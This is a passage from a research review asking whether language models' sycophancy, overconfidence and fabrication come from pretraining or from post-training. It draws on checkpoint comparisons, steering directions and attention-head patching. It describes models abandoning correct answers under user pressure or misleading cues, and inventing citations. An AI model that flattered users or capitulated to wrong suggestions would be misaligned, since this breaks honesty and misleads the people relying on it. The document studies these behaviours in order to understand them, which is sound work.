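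The average correlation between confidence before and after SFT was 0.66 for the small models and 0.41 for the larger ones. Squaring these correlations suggests that roughly 44% and 17% of the variation in confidence carried over. With only nine mixtures, a correlation of 0.41 on one benchmark is compatible with anything from −0.35 to 0.84, so the decline from small to larger models is uncertain.

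A correlation also doesn't measure the overall level of confidence. If SFT raised every model's confidence by 20 points, the correlation would be 1, even though SFT had caused all of the increase. The study therefore shows that pretraining text influences which models end up more confident, but it doesn't show that this text makes them overconfident.

### The experiment that is missing

No study found so far has crossed several pretraining corpora, instruction datasets and rewards and then measured confidence, agreement and fabrication separately. Such an experiment might have these parts:

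| Part | Versions |
|---|---|
| Pretraining text | An ordinary corpus and three altered copies, one for each behaviour |
| Instruction data | The same prompts answered by two assistants that differ in how much they overclaim |
| Final stage | Preference pairs, the same pairs with reversed labels, and an accuracy reward |
| Random seeds | Three, each starting from pretraining |

For fabrication, the altered corpus could repeat more of the facts that would otherwise appear only once. For agreement, it could contain more conversations in which people stand by a correct answer after an objection. For confidence, it could contain more estimates whose stated confidence matches how often the people making them are right. All four corpora should exclude text written by AI assistants, because that text would bring in the effects of earlier post-training. If any stage uses a reward model, it should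 be the same one for every base model, because reward models can inherit preferences from their own pretraining.

The researchers would test every checkpoint, including the base models, in both plain text and a chat format. They would need to report token probabilities separately from stated confidence, and objections that name a wrong answer separately from those that don't. They would also need to report both the share of responses that contain invented sources and the share of citations that are invented.

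Pretraining would account for most of the cost. Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 hours on an H100, a type of AI chip, for each base model. Four corpora and three seeds make 12 base models, or 240,000 hours. SFT takes far less compute, because their SFT data came to 4 billion tokens against 550 billion for the base model. Scaling the hours by token count gives about 145 per run, or 3,500 for all 24 runs. If each of the 72 final-stage runs took 500 hours, which is a guess, they would add 36,000. The total is about 280,000 hours, or $700,000 at an assumed price of $2.50 an hour.

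Three seeds might not be enough. If rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 points, about four seeds per combination are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect of the instruction data within one base. Detecting a 10-point difference between the effects in two bases takes about eight, because that comparison combines the random error of four averages instead of two. With eight seeds, pretraining would take 640,000 hours.

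Models of this size may also know too little to be useful for studying fabrication. After post-training, Tice and colleagues' ordinary model correctly answered only 11% of the questions in PopQA, which are often about obscure subjects. A single run training a similar model on as much text as Olmo 3 was trained on would take roughly 215,000 hours, nearly as much as all 12 smaller runs combined.

Checking the answers would be another large task. Naboulsi's test for invented citations used 3,600 responses per checkpoint. Running it on 12 base models, 24 SFT checkpoints and 72 final checkpoints would produce about 389,000 responses, and a sample from each stage would have to be checked by hand.

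The approach that needs the least compute is to change the text only at the end of base-model training. One shared pretraining run followed by 12 versions of the last 50 billion tokens would take about 40,000 hours instead of 240,000. But it would test only text used late in training, and OpenAI notes that earlier text might have more lasting effects.

Researchers could run a smaller version of this experiment without pretraining new models. The post-training recipes for Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 are public, so researchers could apply each recipe to both the Olmo 3 and Llama 3.1 bases, with three seeds for each of the four combinations. DPO has opposite effects on capitulation in the two released models, and this experiment would show whether that difference follows the recipe or the base. If it follows the base, the experiment couldn't show which feature of the base was responsible.

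## Evidence from inside the model

Examining existing models costs less than pretraining new ones, and researchers can use it to check whether the internal mechanisms behind a behaviour are already present before post-training. Most of the studies found so far that do this across training stages concern agreement with users.

### Finding a direction and steering with it

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each list has 4,096 numbers. To get the direction they used to score training data, Yang and colleagues averaged the activations for answers that agreed with the user and subtracted the average for answers that disagreed. In a model with only two numbers per token, if the average was (3, 1) for agreeing answers and (1, 2) for disagreeing ones, the direction would be (2,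 −1).

Researchers can also steer a model, which means adding a multiple of a direction to its activations while it writes. If the output then shows more of the trait, the direction can affect behaviour.

Researchers usually compare two directions by their cosine, which is 1 if the directions point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

### A sycophancy direction early in pretraining

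Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for such directions in 17 checkpoints from the pretraining of Olmo 3 7B. A base model doesn't reliably follow an instruction to be sycophantic, so they described a character called Alex. In one description Alex is desperate to please, and in its counterpart he values honesty over approval. The model then continued a sentence about Alex, such as one where a friend asks whether a business idea is as brilliant as the friend believes.

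They used five pairs of descriptions and 20 situations. A language model scored each continuation from 0 to 100 for sycophancy and for coherence, and they kept those that scored above 50 on both. The sycophancy direction was the difference between the average activations at layer 16. To test it, they added it to the activations at that layer, scaled to half their typical length, which is a strong push, while the model continued 20 new situations without a description of Alex's character.

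They report that directions for such traits form within the first 0.22% of pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens. The true onset may be earlier, because the method needs a model that can write coherently. Not every trait appeared so soon; humour, for example, was still hard to steer at the end of pretraining.

For comparison, they steered with random directions of the same length and with directions computed with randomly shuffled labels. Neither had much effect, and the real directions' effects were three to ten times as large. The real sycophancy direction raised the score by up to 42.5 points, while the comparison directions usually lowered it.

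These controls show that the contrast between the two sets of text matters, but not that the contrast is about agreement. Text about people-pleasers may also be unusually cheerful. In one sample from a checkpoint at 21 billion tokens, a manager asks Alex whether a new process is an improvement when it clearly isn't. The steered continuation describes clients who love Alex and an excited office. It scored 79 for sycophancy, although Alex never praises the process. In the unsteered continuation, he does call the process a good thing. The early direction may therefore capture a warm tone more than agreement. It also changed considerably later in pretraining, and the earliest directions had a cosine of only about 0.3 with those from the end.

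Directions from early checkpoints still steered the finished assistant. The effect of steering on sycophancy rose after SFT, fell after DPO and changed little with RLVR. The researchers attribute the rise to directions being easier to extract from a model that follows instructions. They conclude that pretraining sets the trait and post-training only adjusts its strength.

The researchers measured how far steering raised the score above its unsteered level, so the fall after DPO doesn't show that the model became less sycophantic. If steering takes the score to 80 both before and after DPO, but the unsteered score rises from 20 to 40, the measured effect drops from 60 to 40 even though the model has become more sycophantic. DPO increased agreement with users in most of the behavioural tests of Olmo 3.

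### Seven misleading cues

In July 2026 Gupta and colleagues reached a conclusion that seems to conflict with this one. They studied seven kinds of misleading cue in multiple-choice questions: a user's suggested answer, a fake earlier answer by the model, an irrelevant fact, an irrelevant argument, a worked example with the wrong label, and two kinds of worked examples with a misleading pattern. A model "flipped" if it answered correctly without the cue but chose the cued option when the cue was present, and "resisted" if it answered correctly both times.

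Outside the Qwen2.5 family, each base model flipped at most 4% as many times as its tuned version, but the base models also had fewer correct answers to abandon. Flips made up 0.3% of flips and resistances combined for the Llama 3.1 base model and 47% for its tuned version. The shares were 6.6% and 50% for Mistral. For Qwen2.5, the base model's share was higher, at 54% compared with 24% for the tuned version.

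In the tuned models, the researchers took the difference between average activations on flipped and resisted prompts. Subtracting this direction restored the correct answer in 7% to 20% of flips, compared with under 5% for a random direction. They couldn't find a direction this way in most base models because there were too few flips. The Llama base model, for example, flipped only 11 times.

They therefore grouped each base model's prompts by whether its tuned version had flipped or kept its answer, then ran the base model on them and checked whether its activations differed between the two groups. A difference might arise only because the flipped questions were harder, so they repeated the test with the cues removed.

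AUROC measures this separation as the chance that a randomly chosen flipped prompt lies further along the direction than a randomly chosen resisted one, so guessing gives 0.5. The tuned models' average AUROCs ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 on datasets not used to find the direction. In the four base models other than Qwen2.5, adding the cue raised the AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.09. The directions in these base models were also nearly at right angles to those in the tuned models, with cosines of 0.04 to 0.10.

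Gupta and colleagues conclude that tuning amplifies the signal three- to fivefold. But they measure the base models' gain against the test without cues and the tuned models' gain against guessing, so the tuned models' gain may partly reflect the difficulty of the questions. The results also differ greatly between cues. For a suggested answer, the cue closest to sycophantic agreement, the base models' AUROC was 0.70 with the cue and 0.54 without it, while the tuned models' was 0.83. For five other cues, the base models averaged 0.54 with the cue and 0.52 without it, and the tuned models averaged 0.73. Base models evidently register a suggested answer, which fits the deference that Yao and colleagues found in every base model.

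Labels borrowed from the tuned model can also miss a tendency in the base model. They mark the questions on which the tuned model gives in, and Huang and Cai found that this pattern forms during post-training. A base model that gave in on different questions would show little signal under these labels.

### The same comparison in plain text

Three months later, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, found that comparing base and tuned models in a chat format is misleading. In that format, four of six base models answered only 11% to 16% of the questions correctly even without a cue, so they had few correct answers to give up. The researchers then had both versions of each model read plain text. The table shows how often each version switched to the cued option, in per cent, on questions that both had answered correctly without a cue:

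| Model | Base, plain text | Tuned, plain text | Base, chat | Tuned, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 69.9 | 62.4 | 0.0 | 62.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.5 | 25.1 | 2.0 | 37.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.1 | 58.4 | 0.0 | 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.8 | 19.3 | 45.9 | 14.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 24.8 | 7.8 | 20.5 | 14.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 33.1 | 43.0 | 19.4 | 77.4 |

In plain text, tuning significantly reduced cue-following in four of the six models. It increased cue-following in OLMo 2, but the increase wasn't significant when the researchers scored the written answers instead of the letter probabilities. The July finding that base models rarely follow cues therefore doesn't hold in plain text, a format these models can use.

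To find out why tuned models follow misleading cues in chat, Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 base model on 200 ordinary assistant examples that contained no such cues. On questions where Llama's Instruct version follows the cue, the fine-tuned model chose the cued option 86% to 94% of the time, compared with 80% for Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint, which was trained on 939,000 examples. Fine-tuning on 200 coding examples had almost as large an effect. Without any fine-tuning, putting eight ordinary chat turns before the question raised the base model's rate from 22% to 69%. On another set of questions, the same text had no such effect without the user and assistant labels.

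Post-training can therefore produce this behaviour in chat without sycophantic examples or a reward for agreement. The base model already follows cues in plain text and seems to start doing so in chat once it learns to answer questions there. Someone who compared checkpoints only in chat format would attribute the whole change to SFT.

### Which attention heads are shared

Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, and Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 of them. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, September 2026) identifies the heads that matter when a user states a wrong opinion.

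Researchers chose science questions that the model answered correctly on its own but got wrong after the user named a wrong option. They ran each question with and without the user's opinion, then copied one attention head's output from the run without the opinion into the run with it. If this moved the answer back towards the correct one, the head helped to cause the switch. In Llama 3.1 Instruct, a group of early heads carries the user's opinion to the position in the text where the model will answer, and later heads retrieve an answer. Replacing the outputs of four early heads cut the share of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%.

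They then compared the base and Instruct versions. A head's effect is the share of the shift towards the wrong answer (or, for late heads, towards a relabelled correct answer) that replacing its output undoes:

| | Early heads (opinion) | Late heads (answer) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared among each version's ten strongest | 7 | 9 |
| Correlation between effects in the two versions | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Average effect of the ten strongest, base | 5% | 12% |
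| Average effect of the ten strongest, Instruct | 12% | 12% |

Most of the mechanism was therefore present before post-training, and the part that carries the opinion became stronger. The early heads in the last two rows were chosen because they were strong in the Instruct version, which exaggerates the growth. A regression across all early heads gives a slope of 1.33, which suggests a smaller increase. Some of the growth may also come from the prompt format, since the Instruct version received its prompts in a chat template and the base version received them in plain text.

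A head can have a larger effect because its own weights have changed or because it receives different input. In their October study, Gupta and colleagues copied the base model's weights for six important heads into Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint. These weights determine what a head attends to and what it outputs. The checkpoint still followed cues 81% to 82% of the time, compared with 80% before, so the important change must be elsewhere in the model.

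These findings may not extend to all forms of agreement. On free-form questions, resetting the October study's main heads reversed only 16% of flips in Gemma 2 2B and 7% in Llama 3.1, although Chen and colleagues found that largely the same early heads carried a stated opinion in such questions. A challenge that names no alternative also works through partly different heads, which suppress the model's original answer. Chen and colleagues didn't look for these heads in the base model, where Yao and colleagues found this kind of capitulation largely absent.

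### Capacity and tendency

Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested whether a model can represent a character who flatters people. In July, Gupta and colleagues tested whether a model gives up its own answer when the prompt hints at another. A model could easily do the first and not the second, so the two studies were compatible even before the October results.

A base model has to predict novels, forum threads and letters of recommendation, so it needs some way to represent flattery. That ability does not show that the model tends to flatter when nothing in the prompt calls for it. Olmo 3's base model has directions for both sycophancy and evil, and the evil direction forms at least as early. Steering along the evil direction makes the output more evil, but without steering the model scored only 1.5 out of 100 for evil on the same kind of prompt. A sycophancy direction is likewise weak evidence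 that a base model tends to be sycophantic.

Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *No Matter Who You Are*, found a similar gap between what a model represents and how it behaves. They studied directions related to whether text is addressed to someone in the base and tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Both versions were about equally good at working out whom a speaker was addressing, and removing the directions usually made both worse at it. But steering with these directions changed sycophancy significantly and in the expected way in 112 of 120 comparisons for the tuned models and only 4 of 64 for the base models.

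The researchers also took a single direction from the base model and added it to both versions of Gemma. Adding it raised the log-odds of agreeing with a user's wrong answer by 5.2 in the tuned version and lowered them by 0.1 in the base version. The base models may have done poorly partly because the tests were written for assistants. Still, the results suggest that tuning strengthened the link between being addressed and agreeing.

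Successful steering doesn't show how training produced a behaviour. Suppose a model's tendency to agree increases with the sum of two internal quantities, x and y. Increasing x would make the model more agreeable both before and after fine-tuning, even if fine-tuning itself had increased only y.

Real models seem to have several routes to the same trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted directions for evil from character descriptions, dialogues and stories. The cosines between these directions were below 0.5, yet each direction also raised the evil score on the other kinds of prompt. In dialogues, the direction from stories raised the score by 25.5 points, while the direction from dialogues raised it by 18.8. At most one of these directions could be the exact one along which later training moved the model.

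### Testing what training changed

Experiments on successive checkpoints can come closer to showing what training changed. In their October study, Gupta and colleagues found that misleading cues had a larger effect after the final reinforcement-learning stage than after DPO in 12 of 13 comparisons, across several sizes of Tülu 3 and OLMo 2. For Tülu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, they then swapped attention patterns between the DPO and final checkpoints in six middle layers. These patterns determine how much each attention head draws on each token. When the misleading cue was a suggested answer, the swap moved each checkpoint's susceptibility 61% to 73% of the way to the other's.

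In Tülu 3, some random sets of layers at first worked about as well, because they included a layer with an important head. When the researchers excluded such layers, none of 20 random sets in either model changed susceptibility by as much as 30% of the difference. Much of what the last stage changed is therefore in the attention of the middle layers, which comparing behaviour alone could not have shown.

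Researchers could also intervene during training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes a method in which developers add a trait's direction to the activations during fine-tuning, so that the model can fit the data without shifting in that direction. If Olmo 3 were less sycophantic after SFT with this method than after ordinary SFT, that would be evidence that SFT normally moves the model along the sycophancy direction. The test would also need to measure sycophancy in the model's behaviour, since a smaller shift in activations doesn't guarantee a change in behaviour.

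The same approach could help explain fabrication. Sun and colleagues cite work by Ferrando and colleagues (2025) that links hallucination to an internal signal of whether the model has information about the person or thing it is asked about. Researchers could track this signal through base, SFT and DPO checkpoints, and change it at each one, to test whether post-training weakens the signal or trains the model to answer despite it.
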